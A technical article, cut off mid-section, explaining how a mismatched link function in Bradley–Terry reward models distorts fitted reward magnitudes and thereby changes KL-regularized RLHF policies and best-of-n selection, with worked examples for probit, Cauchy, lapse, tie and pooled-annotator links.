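# Link function error in preference-based reward models: distorted reward magnitudes and their effect on KL-regularized RLHF and best-of-n

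## Comparisons, link functions, the KL penalty and best-of-n

Link function error is a mismatch between how people's preferences depend on the quality of the responses they compare and how a reward model assumes they do. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that its responses suit human judgement. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a second neural network, learns from many of these choices to give any response a numerical score, which developers use to adjust the language model.

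The comparisons record only which response won. Fitting scores to them requires a link function, a rule that relates the difference between two scores to the probability of winning. Most developers use the logistic function. If people's choices follow some other curve, the fitted scores exaggerate some differences and understate others, and this distortion can affect the language model's behaviour.

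### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and recommended checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

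Such a record has three parts: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the other response y_l. The reward model r(x, y) is often a pretrained language model in which developers have replaced the final output layer with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

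This is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). The log-odds of that preference, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward difference. All logarithms here are natural.

For example, a prompt might have five possible responses, A to E, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If Bradley–Terry holds, annotators prefer the higher-reward response in 73% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, 95% when they differ by 3, and 98% when they differ by 4. If the reward model correctly scores D 2 higher than B, the loss is 0.13 when an annotator prefers D and 2.13 when an annotator prefers B. Over many comparisons of D and B, the average loss is smallest when σ of the fitted reward difference equals the share of annotators who chose D.

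Real labels are noisy enough to keep such shares well below 100%. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four responses in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models. On two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. Random guessing would give 25%.

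Nobody observes these shares directly, however. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears in only one comparison. The network has to pool evidence across responses with similar features, and the assumed link determines how it converts the pooled wins into distances.

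### The link function as a description of noise

The usual justification for a link function is random utility. Each response has a fixed value r(y), and at the moment of judgement the annotator perceives that value plus some noise ε. The annotator prefers y to y′ when

r(y) + ε > r(y′) + ε′, that is, when ε′ − ε < r(y) − r(y′).

Let Δ be the reward difference on the right, and let F be the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference ε′ − ε. The probability of preferring y is then F(Δ). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the general requirements that F increases and that F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that swapping the two responses swaps their probabilities. The true link is the F that generates the labels, and the assumed link is the F that the developer uses in the loss.

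The distribution of the noise on each response determines the link F. If the noise is independent across responses and follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the same spread, the difference between two noise terms is logistic and F is σ. If the noise is Gaussian, F is the normal distribution function, which gives the Thurstone or probit model. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* proves that, for pair comparisons, Gumbel noise is not the only noise that leads to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. An auditor with pairwise data can therefore hope to learn F, but not the distribution of the noise on a single response.

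Noise in comparisons can come from variation within one person or from differences between people. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone supposed that an observer's reaction to a specimen of handwriting fluctuates from one occasion to the next. He spaced his scale so that these fluctuations would be normal by definition, but he still thought the choice of distribution could be tested. He reported that a rectangular distribution gives gross discrepancies between predicted and observed proportions, and he proposed comparing triangular and other shapes with the normal one. For a group of judges, he treated normality as an assumption rather than a definition, safe only if no faction is prejudiced for or against particular features of the specimens. In Sun and colleagues' account of annotation for reward models, the noise comes from differences between people. Each annotator judges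 deterministically but with a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. By Thurstone's condition, normality is not a safe assumption for a pool of annotators split over, say, long answers or blunt refusals.

The logistic shape is thus an empirical claim about annotators, and developers usually adopt it without checking it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a structural assumption that the preference distribution may not satisfy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which presents an algorithm for unknown links, states that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood requires knowing the link, and that almost all algorithms in the literature use one.

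### What comparisons cannot determine

Even with the right link and unlimited labels, comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every difference between them, and so every preference probability, unchanged. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot establish whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another.

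The labels also leave the unit of reward undetermined. Suppose annotators choose according to σ(μΔ), where a larger μ means less noise. Doubling μ and halving all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels determine only the product of μ and the rewards. Bierlaire makes this point in *Note on the scale parameter* for the logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several options. He notes that researchers set μ to 1 by convention, but the parameter still exists even though it can't be estimated from the data. If a more careful group of annotators had the same values as the first group and half the noise, the fitted rewards for A to E would run from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 4.

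Reward is therefore measured in units of noise. According to *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for SAS statistical software, coefficients in a choice model express effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors, and the standard logit model sets the variance of the noise on each option at π²/6, about 1.6. Other links use different units, so the same preference rate gives a different reward gap. If 73% of annotators prefer the same response in a pair, Bradley–Terry puts the two responses 1.00 apart. A Gaussian link whose noise difference has standard deviation 1 puts them 0.62 apart, and Thurstone's simplest case, whose unit is the standard deviation of the noise on a single item, puts them 0.87 apart.

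Some developers then rescale the reward again. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's outputs, to keep the scale consistent across training. If the five-response prompt were the only one, and the original model produced A to E with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, rewards that ranged from 0 to 4 would then range from roughly −0.97 to 2.84.

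### The KL penalty and exponential tilting

Developers rarely maximize the fitted reward alone. The language model could drift to odd responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance from a reference policy π_ref, the model from which optimization starts. ("Policy" here means the probability distribution over responses to a prompt.) The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

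KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under π_ref. The objective for each prompt is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. A smaller β lets the policy move further. Notation varies: Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write τ for this coefficient, while Halpern and colleagues write β for its inverse.

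The objective has an exact solution, which goes by the name of exponential tilting:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this is substituted into J, the π_ref terms cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

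For the five responses and β = 1, the calculation is short:

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | exp(r) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.074 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.151 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.274 |
| D | 3 | 0.08 | 20.09 | 1.607 | 0.298 |
| E | 4 | 0.02 | 54.60 | 1.092 | 0.203 |

The products add up to Z = 5.39. The mean reward rises from 1.02 under the reference policy to 2.40, at a KL divergence of 0.72, so the objective is 1.68. A policy that always answered E would get a reward of 4, but its divergence would be log(1/0.02) = 3.91, so the objective would be 0.09.

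The ratio of two probabilities shows how the reward enters:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing here, as in the comparisons, but the size of each reward difference matters because it appears in an exponent. Under the reference policy, E is one-twentieth as likely as A. The reward gap of 4 multiplies that ratio by 54.6, which makes E 2.7 times as likely as A.

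A real language model has far too many possible responses to compute the sum in Z, so developers approximate the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the logistic loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO still assumes the same link function.

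Some developers set a KL budget κ, a fixed limit on the divergence, and adjust β to meet it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. Their controller raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below, by at most 2% per step.

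### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses the reward model without changing the language model. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores affects the choice. In the example, the system returns E whenever it draws E at least once, so with n = 4 the probability of E rises from 0.02 to 1 − 0.98⁴, about 0.08.

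Best-of-n still defines a policy with its own KL divergence from π_ref, which the literature commonly reports as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example in which the gap between the formula and the true value grows without limit. For the five responses and n = 4, the gap is small, since the formula gives 0.64 and the exact value is 0.59.

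*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softened variant of best-of-n that picks one of the n draws at random, with weights that increase with the score. At one extreme of its temperature setting, the variant matches the reference policy, and at the other it matches ordinary best-of-n. Between the extremes, the sizes of the score differences matter again.

### Scale, shape and order errors

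Three kinds of error in a fitted reward affect these procedures very differently. With a scale error, the fitted reward equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus a constant for each prompt. Fitted rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the five responses are an example. A scale error affects the tilted policy like a change of β. A shape error keeps the true order, but the fitted differences are not a constant multiple of the true ones, as with 0, 1, 2, 2.7 and 3. An order error ranks some responses to a prompt wrongly, for instance by placing D above E.

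Researchers disagree about how much of this a reward model has to get right. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough, because an increasing transformation of the reward does not change which responses are best. This is true for best-of-n. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) seeks the best policy within a divergence limit, and requires the reward to be correct up to a single positive factor and a constant for each prompt, which rules out shape errors as well. The tilting formula supports this requirement. In the shape error example above, the gap between D and E shrinks from 1 to 0.3. The order is unchanged, but at β = 1 the distorted reward multiplies the odds of E against D by 1.35, instead of the true reward's 2.72.

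## Calculating the reward distortion for a given true link

Once the true link is known, we can calculate the size of a shape error, such as the one that shrank the gap between D and E from 1 to 0.3. The calculation is exact for a single pair of responses.

Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by Δ, and annotators prefer the better one with probability F(Δ). As with D and B earlier, the average Bradley–Terry loss over many labels is smallest at the fitted difference d for which σ(d) equals that probability. Solving σ(d) = F(Δ) for d gives the log-odds of the preference:

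g(Δ) = log(F(Δ)/(1 − F(Δ))).

This function is the distortion curve. If F is logistic, g(Δ) = Δ and there is no distortion. *When Less Is More* (2025), a paper on ranking from graded comparisons, calls the same function the "strength link function" and shows that it increases and is symmetric about zero whenever the noise is symmetric. The better response of a pair therefore always gets the higher fitted reward, and only the size of the gap between the two rewards is distorted.

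The slope of the curve is g′(Δ) = F′(Δ)/(F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))). A symmetric link has F(0) = 1/2, so the slope at zero is 4F′(0), where F′(0) is the density of the noise difference at zero. The curve is almost straight near zero, so the error in small reward differences is mostly one of scale. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the equivalent scale correction for DPO, which is to use β/s as the coefficient in the loss, where β is the KL coefficient and s is the scale of the annotators' noise. Shape error comes from changes in the slope at larger reward differences.

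### Five non-logistic links

To show the effect of each link, the running example keeps the true rewards of A to E at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and changes only the noise.

If the noise difference is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, F is the normal distribution function Φ, and the slope at zero is 4/√(2π), or about 1.60. For large Δ, the probability of preferring the worse response is close to φ(Δ)/Δ, where φ is the normal density. This gives

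g(Δ) ≈ Δ²/2 + log Δ + 0.92,

in which the quadratic term soon dominates. Annotators would prefer A to E about once in 32,000 comparisons, and the fitted difference would be 10.36 instead of 4.

Cauchy noise also has a bell-shaped density, but extreme values are much more common. Its link is F(Δ) = 1/2 + arctan(Δ)/π, which gives a distortion curve with a slope of 4/π, about 1.27, at zero. For large Δ, 1 − F(Δ) is close to 1/(πΔ), so the curve grows like log(πΔ), and each doubling of the true difference adds only about 0.69 to the fitted one.

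If the noise difference is uniform between −a and a, the link is a straight line, F(Δ) = 1/2 + Δ/(2a), until it reaches 1 at Δ = a. The distortion curve is log((a + Δ)/(a − Δ)), which becomes infinite at a because every annotator agrees (a later section covers near-certain preferences). In the *Sign-SZPO* experiments, most of the learning algorithms performed significantly worse when simulated preferences followed this link but the algorithms assumed a logistic one.

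If annotators answer at random in a share ε of comparisons and follow Bradley–Terry in the rest, then F(Δ) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(Δ). The fitted difference, as a function of the true difference Δ, has slope 1 − ε at zero. The worse response is still preferred with probability at least ε/2 however large Δ is, so the fitted difference cannot exceed log((2 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, this ceiling is 2.94.

The last link is an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one moved to the left by c and the other to the right:

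F(Δ) = ½σ(Δ − c) + ½σ(Δ + c).

Its distortion curve is fairly flat near zero and steeper beyond.

| True link | F(Δ) | Slope at 0 | g(1) | g(2) | g(3) | g(4) | g(4)/g(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | σ(Δ) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Probit | Φ(Δ) | 1.60 | 1.67 | 3.76 | 6.61 | 10.36 | 6.2 |
| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(Δ)/π | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 2.47 | 2.2 |
| Lapse rate 10% | 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.28 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
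| Uniform, a = 4 | 1/2 + Δ/8 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.95 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Shifted logistics, c = 2 | ½σ(Δ − 2) + ½σ(Δ + 2) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.83 | 2.74 | 6.1 |

The last column separates shape from scale. A pure scale error leaves the ratio at 4.

These values apply to one pair at a time. Under probit, the fitted difference between A and C is 3.76, but the differences from A to B and from B to C add up to only 3.34. No set of rewards can match all three differences, so a fit to many pairs at once can only approximate the single-pair values, as the next section explains.

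### Light and heavy tails

When F(Δ) is close to 1, g(Δ) is close to −log(1 − F(Δ)), so the distortion at large Δ depends only on how fast the error probability 1 − F(Δ) falls. With logistic noise, each extra unit of reward difference divides the error probability by about e and raises the log-odds by about 1. The error probability falls faster when the noise has lighter tails than the logistic, as Gaussian and uniform noise do, and this stretches large differences, while heavier-tailed noise such as Cauchy compresses them. Lapses are an extreme case of heavy tails, equivalent to noise that is occasionally infinite.

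Identifying light tails requires comparing large and small differences under the same link, because a fitted difference can be too large even when the tails are heavy. Under Cauchy noise, which is heavy-tailed, the fitted gap between A and B is 1.10, slightly above the true value, while the gap between A and E falls from 4 to 2.47.

The tails also don't determine the whole curve. The shifted logistics have the same exponential tail as an ordinary logistic, and far from zero their distortion curve rises by 1 per unit of true difference, but it stays about 1.33 below the true difference. The fit shrinks small differences by more than half and large ones by a much smaller fraction, so it still exaggerates large differences relative to small ones.

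*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) lists alternatives including the Weibull and complementary log-log models, and states that Bradley–Terry and probit are often the most accurate when options have similar utilities. The choice between those two makes little difference in that range, because a rescaled logistic curve follows the probit curve closely up to a true difference of 1. A dataset of near-equal pairs can therefore fit both links well and still leave the distance between A and E uncertain by a large factor.

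### Random answers and forced choices

In an early RLHF paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Annotators took three to five seconds on the average comparison. Because people make some errors even when the reward difference is extreme, the researchers fitted their reward model with a lapse rate, a 10% chance that an annotator answers uniformly at random. They assumed this rate rather than estimating it.

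Their adjustment includes lapses in the assumed link, so they cause no distortion if the assumed lapse rate is right. If the true rate is 10% and a developer fits the plain Bradley–Terry model to the same labels, the gap between A and E falls to 2.65. Even a 1% lapse rate reduces it to 3.76 and caps fitted gaps at 5.29.

An annotator's lapse rate may vary with working conditions. Perception researchers routinely include lapse rates when they fit response curves, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives such curves from a model in which information is costly to acquire. In its simulations, raising the incentive for a correct answer from 20 to 160 units cut the lapse rate at the lower end of the curve from 0.208 to 0.009. This result is theoretical, but if it carries over to annotators, pay and instructions would change the ceiling on fitted rewards. If lapse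 rates were equal at both ends of the curve, the same increase in incentive would raise the ceiling from 1.34 to 4.70.

Forced choices produce the shifted logistics. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, start from a version of Bradley–Terry in which annotators can see two responses as equal. The probability that an annotator clearly prefers y is σ(Δ − log θ), and the probability of clearly preferring the other response is σ(−Δ − log θ). The rest are ties, which become more common as θ rises above 1. If the form offers only two buttons and annotators choose at random in a tie, the link is the mixture above with c = log θ, and the distortion curve has a closed form:

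g(Δ) = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the fit understates every difference, but by less than log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). With c = 2, θ is about 7.4, annotators judge two equally good responses to be tied 76% of the time, and the bound is 1.33.

Letting annotators choose a tie does not remove the distortion if the loss counts a tie as half a vote for each response, as it did in the work of Christiano and colleagues. The average label for a pair and the fitted reward difference are then the same as if annotators had settled ties by tossing a coin.

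To show that the effect could matter in practice, Liu and colleagues cite ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's large public preference dataset. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average fitted difference was between −0.6 and 2.94, a range in which forced ties can remove a considerable fraction of the true difference. But these are Bradley–Terry estimates, so the same distortion may already affect them. Human data with tie labels are scarce, and the paper's experiments use ties labelled by language models.

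### Pooling annotators

Annotators who each follow Bradley–Terry exactly can still produce a non-logistic link as a group. Suppose two equally large groups agree on the rewards of A to E, but one judges carefully, with preference probability σ(2Δ), and the other hurriedly, with probability σ(Δ/2). Fitting either group alone would produce only a scale error. The pooled link is

F(Δ) = ½σ(2Δ) + ½σ(Δ/2).

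The average curve's log-odds are 1.11, 1.79, 2.28 and 2.76 at differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the curve were logistic, its log-odds would grow in proportion to Δ and reach 4.43 at a difference of 4. They grow more slowly because almost all the errors on easy pairs come from the hurried group. The slope of the log-odds starts at 1.25, the mean of the two groups' slopes, and falls towards 0.5, the hurried group's slope. Annotators who answer everything at random are the limiting case, with a slope of zero, so a few of them in the pool have the same effect as a lapse rate.

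*PEBS* (2026), which calibrates reward models to individual raters, notes that the usual training loss discards the annotator's identity. A single model is therefore fit to raters who use a 0–100 score scale in systematically different ways.

Groups can also differ in values. If a share s of annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else, the pooled link is

(1 − s)σ(Δ) + sσ(−Δ) = s + (1 − 2s)σ(Δ),

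which is the lapse formula with ε = 2s. The pooled labels from a population with 5% dissenters therefore have the same distribution as those from one in which everybody answers 10% of comparisons at random. The fitted rewards are identical, although an auditor might want to discard careless answers and keep honest dissent. Halpern and colleagues criticize standard RLHF on related grounds, since it treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a more general result by Qin and colleagues: pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed population, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

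Disagreement over a particular feature is harder to describe with a single curve. Suppose half the annotators add 2 to the reward of the longer answer and the other half subtract 2. Pairs with different lengths then follow the average of the two shifted logistics, but pairs with equal lengths follow an ordinary logistic link. At a true difference of 1, annotators prefer the better response 61% of the time when the lengths differ and 73% when they are equal. Sun and colleagues justify Bradley–Terry by assuming that the difference in annotator bias has the same distribution for all prompts and responses, which rules this case out. Kallus leaves the shape of the link unspecified but still uses one link for every pair. When annotators split this way, an auditor needs a separate distortion curve for each type of pair.

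Taking a majority vote before training exaggerates reward differences, which is the opposite of the effect of pooling careful and hurried annotators. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments replace the share of annotators who prefer a response with the majority's choice. If three annotators each prefer the better response independently with probability p = σ(Δ), the majority prefers it with probability 3p² − 2p³. For true reward differences Δ of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the log-odds of the majority preferring the better response are 1.53, 3.20, 5.02 and 6.95. The slope of these log-odds with respect to Δ is 1.5 at zero and approaches 2 as Δ grows.

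*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) reviews a family of links, proposed by Stern, in which the same formula appears. Each link models a game in which two players score points at random, at rates that depend on their strengths, and the first to reach s points wins. With s = 1 the link is logistic, and as s grows it approaches a step function, where the stronger player always wins. A majority vote among 2s − 1 independent annotators gives exactly this link, so larger panels stretch large differences more. The effect is weaker if the annotators share some noise, for example because the same formatting misleads them all.

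### Evidence from people and AI judges

There is little direct evidence on the shape of annotators' links. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic curve replaced the Gaussian one in models of competitive games because it fit the data better and was mathematically convenient, but that evidence is about players rather than people reading chatbot answers. Yamasaki estimates the link from data instead of assuming it, and reports better predictions on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results.

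The clearest test of a lapse rate on human data comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They taught online participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, so the true rewards were known, and collected 1,812 preferences between short segments of play. They then added a lapse rate, a constant probability of a random answer, to three logistic preference models that differed in how they valued a segment. The average prediction loss on held-out data did not change for any of the models, remaining at 0.620, 0.573 and 0.548.

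This is evidence against a large lapse rate in that group, though not strong evidence. The researchers screened their participants, which may have removed the most careless. A loss of 0.548 is about what a model would get by correctly predicting a preference rate of 76%, which suggests that few preferences were close to certain. The lapse row of the table shows that at moderate preference rates, lapses have nearly the same effect as a slightly smaller reward scale, and the models could adjust that scale.

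Other work on human preferences keeps the link fixed and varies the rest. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training or interface design can bring people's choices closer to a chosen preference model. To score the models, it scales the true reward by several multipliers and keeps the best fit, but it always uses a logistic function to turn rewards into probabilities. Its results are therefore informative about what people value in a segment and how noisy their choices are, but cannot be used to distinguish a logistic link from a probit one.

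*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) comes closer to testing the logistic form. It uses PRISM, other preference datasets, and public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. It reports failures of Luce's choice axiom in the Arena data. For pairs, the axiom implies that the log-odds of D over B equal the log-odds of D over C plus those of C over B. If all pairs share a single link, this holds only if the link is logistic, up to scale. But the failures involve similar models, and similarity can change the noise as well as the reward difference. Two similar answers may share much of their noise, which would make a small difference between them easier to notice. The result is evidence against one logistic link for every pair, but it doesn't show which curve should replace it.

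Studies of how reliable language models are as judges also tend to assume the logistic form. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge's impression as the true quality plus logistic noise, and describes the logistic distribution function as "convenient". It lets the amount of noise differ between variants of the judge's prompt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the log-odds of each judge's verdict as a linear function of a preference shared by the whole panel. Each judge has its own slope and its own bias towards one of the candidates.

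If slopes vary between judges, pooling their verdicts compresses large differences, as with the careful and hurried annotators. If judges tend to prefer whichever response comes first and the order is random, half the verdicts shift up and half shift down by the same amount, which again gives the shifted logistics. A developer who pools AI judges can therefore get link error even if the logistic assumption holds for each judge separately.

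The link may also vary with the task. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses a multi-option form of Bradley–Terry to convert reward models' scores for four candidate responses into probabilities. It then compares these probabilities with the correct answers in the RewardBench2 benchmark. It describes mathematics and precise instruction-following as closer to step-function tasks, because a small error can ruin a response. This is only indirect evidence about links, since benchmark answers are not annotators' votes. If annotators also choose almost deterministically between a correct and an incorrect proof, the Bradley–Terry fit will exaggerate reward differences far more on such prompts than on prompts about style, even within one dataset.

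## Finding the reward that the Bradley–Terry fit returns

The distortion curve describes single pairs, but the differences between fitted rewards have to add up across responses. A fit that reproduced the curve for every pair would therefore need

g(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = g(Δ₁) + g(Δ₂)

for all reward differences. This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through the origin, g(Δ) = cΔ. The true link would then be σ(cΔ), a logistic curve in different units. Under any other link, some sets of three responses have preference rates that no Bradley–Terry rewards can match.

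### The closest Bradley–Terry model

With unlimited labels, the fit settles on a compromise. Let r_i be the true reward of response i, r̂_i its fitted reward, and w_ij the share of comparisons between i and j. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the average loss splits into two parts:

loss = constant + Σ w_ij KL(F(r_i − r_j) ‖ σ(r̂_i − r̂_j)).

Each KL term is the divergence between two coin tosses, one with the true preference probability and one with the fitted probability. The constant does not depend on the reward model, so the fit returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a KL projection.

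Setting the derivative with respect to r̂_i to zero gives one condition for each response:

Σ_j w_ij σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) = Σ_j w_ij F(r_i − r_j).

The fitted model matches each response's overall win rate but can be wrong about which of two responses is preferred. Close pairs also influence the fit more than lopsided ones because, near the optimum, a small error in a fitted reward difference increases the loss in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the pair's preference probability. The same error adds about 13 times as much loss for a pair at 50% as for a pair at 98%, and 250 times as much as for a pair at 99.9%.

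The paper's synthetic test uses 16 items with true scores between −1 and 1 and trains a small neural network on two sets of comparisons. The first set follows Bradley–Terry, and the second departs from it in a way that leaves the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square distance from that model fell from about 0.25 to 0.098 for the first set and 0.073 for the second. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second.

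More labels therefore bring the reward closer to the projection but do not remove the error in the probabilities. The test does not measure how far the projection is from people's true rewards, because the researchers chose a perturbation that kept the target fixed, whereas a wrong link usually moves it.

"Closest" also depends on the measure of distance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a Bradley–Terry score for ranking language models by ordinary least squares on the log-odds, which gives equal weight to errors in log-odds at preference probabilities of 99.9% and 50%. This method and maximum likelihood have the same target when Bradley–Terry holds, but otherwise they can give different rewards from the same data. For responses with true rewards of 0, 2 and 4 under a probit link, the least-squares scores are 0, 4.71 and 9.41,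 while maximum likelihood gives 0, 3.78 and 7.56.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO makes a similar projection when the labels follow Bradley–Terry but the language model is not flexible enough to represent the true reward. DPO then finds the closest reward that the model can represent, again weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. The paper also shows that the trained model can reverse a preference or earn a lower average reward than the original model. With either a wrong link or an inflexible model, the result depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

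*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions. For example, a developer might pair outputs of a strong model with outputs of a weak one and label the strong model's output as the winner. The fitted reward is then the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. It measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which may differ from how much people would like it. The independence fails if the developer makes the winning response by editing the losing one.

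### How the choice of pairs changes the reward

Three responses with true rewards of 0, 2 and 4 are enough to show the effect of the comparison design. Suppose that the true link is probit and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. By symmetry, the fitted rewards are 0, a and 2a, and the win-rate condition for the best response is

σ(a) + σ(2a) = Φ(2) + Φ(4) = 1.97722.

The solution is a = 3.78, so the fitted gaps from the lowest response are 3.78 and 7.56. If annotators compare the other two responses only with the lowest one, each gap is fitted separately, and the gaps are the single-pair values of 3.76 and 10.36. The annotators and the true rewards are the same in both cases. Under the equal design, the fit is less accurate on the widest pair because the error there adds little to the loss. A gap of 7.56 predicts a preference rate of 99.95%, and the true rate is 99.997%.

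We apply the same calculation to the running example, still with a probit link, under four designs. One design draws both responses from the reference policy.

| Comparisons | A | B | C | D | E | (E − A)/(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| All pairs equally | 0 | 1.74 | 3.54 | 5.34 | 7.08 | 4.1 |
| Pairs drawn from the reference policy | 0 | 1.71 | 3.49 | 5.28 | 7.13 | 4.2 |
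| Each response against A | 0 | 1.67 | 3.76 | 6.61 | 10.36 | 6.2 |
| Each response against C | 0 | 2.09 | 3.76 | 5.43 | 7.52 | 3.6 |

Comparing every response with a weak baseline stretches the top of the reward scale, while using a middling baseline slightly stretches both ends relative to the middle. When annotators compare all pairs, most of the shape error disappears and a scale error of about 1.8 remains. This happens because neighbouring responses have moderate preference rates, so their comparisons dominate the fit, and the large gaps are roughly sums of the small ones. The distortion curve can therefore greatly overstate the shape error in a reward model trained on a good mix of pairs. The result is similar with Cauchy noise, where comparing all pairs equally gives fitted rewards of 0, 0.84, 1.65, 2.46 and 3.30, although comparing only A and E gives a gap of 2.47.

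This near-proportionality depends on A to E being evenly spaced. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, preferences follow a probit link, and each pair is compared equally often, the fitted gaps between neighbours are 1.67 and 6.76. The upper gap is 4.05 times the lower one, while the true ratio is 3.

### A design that reverses the order

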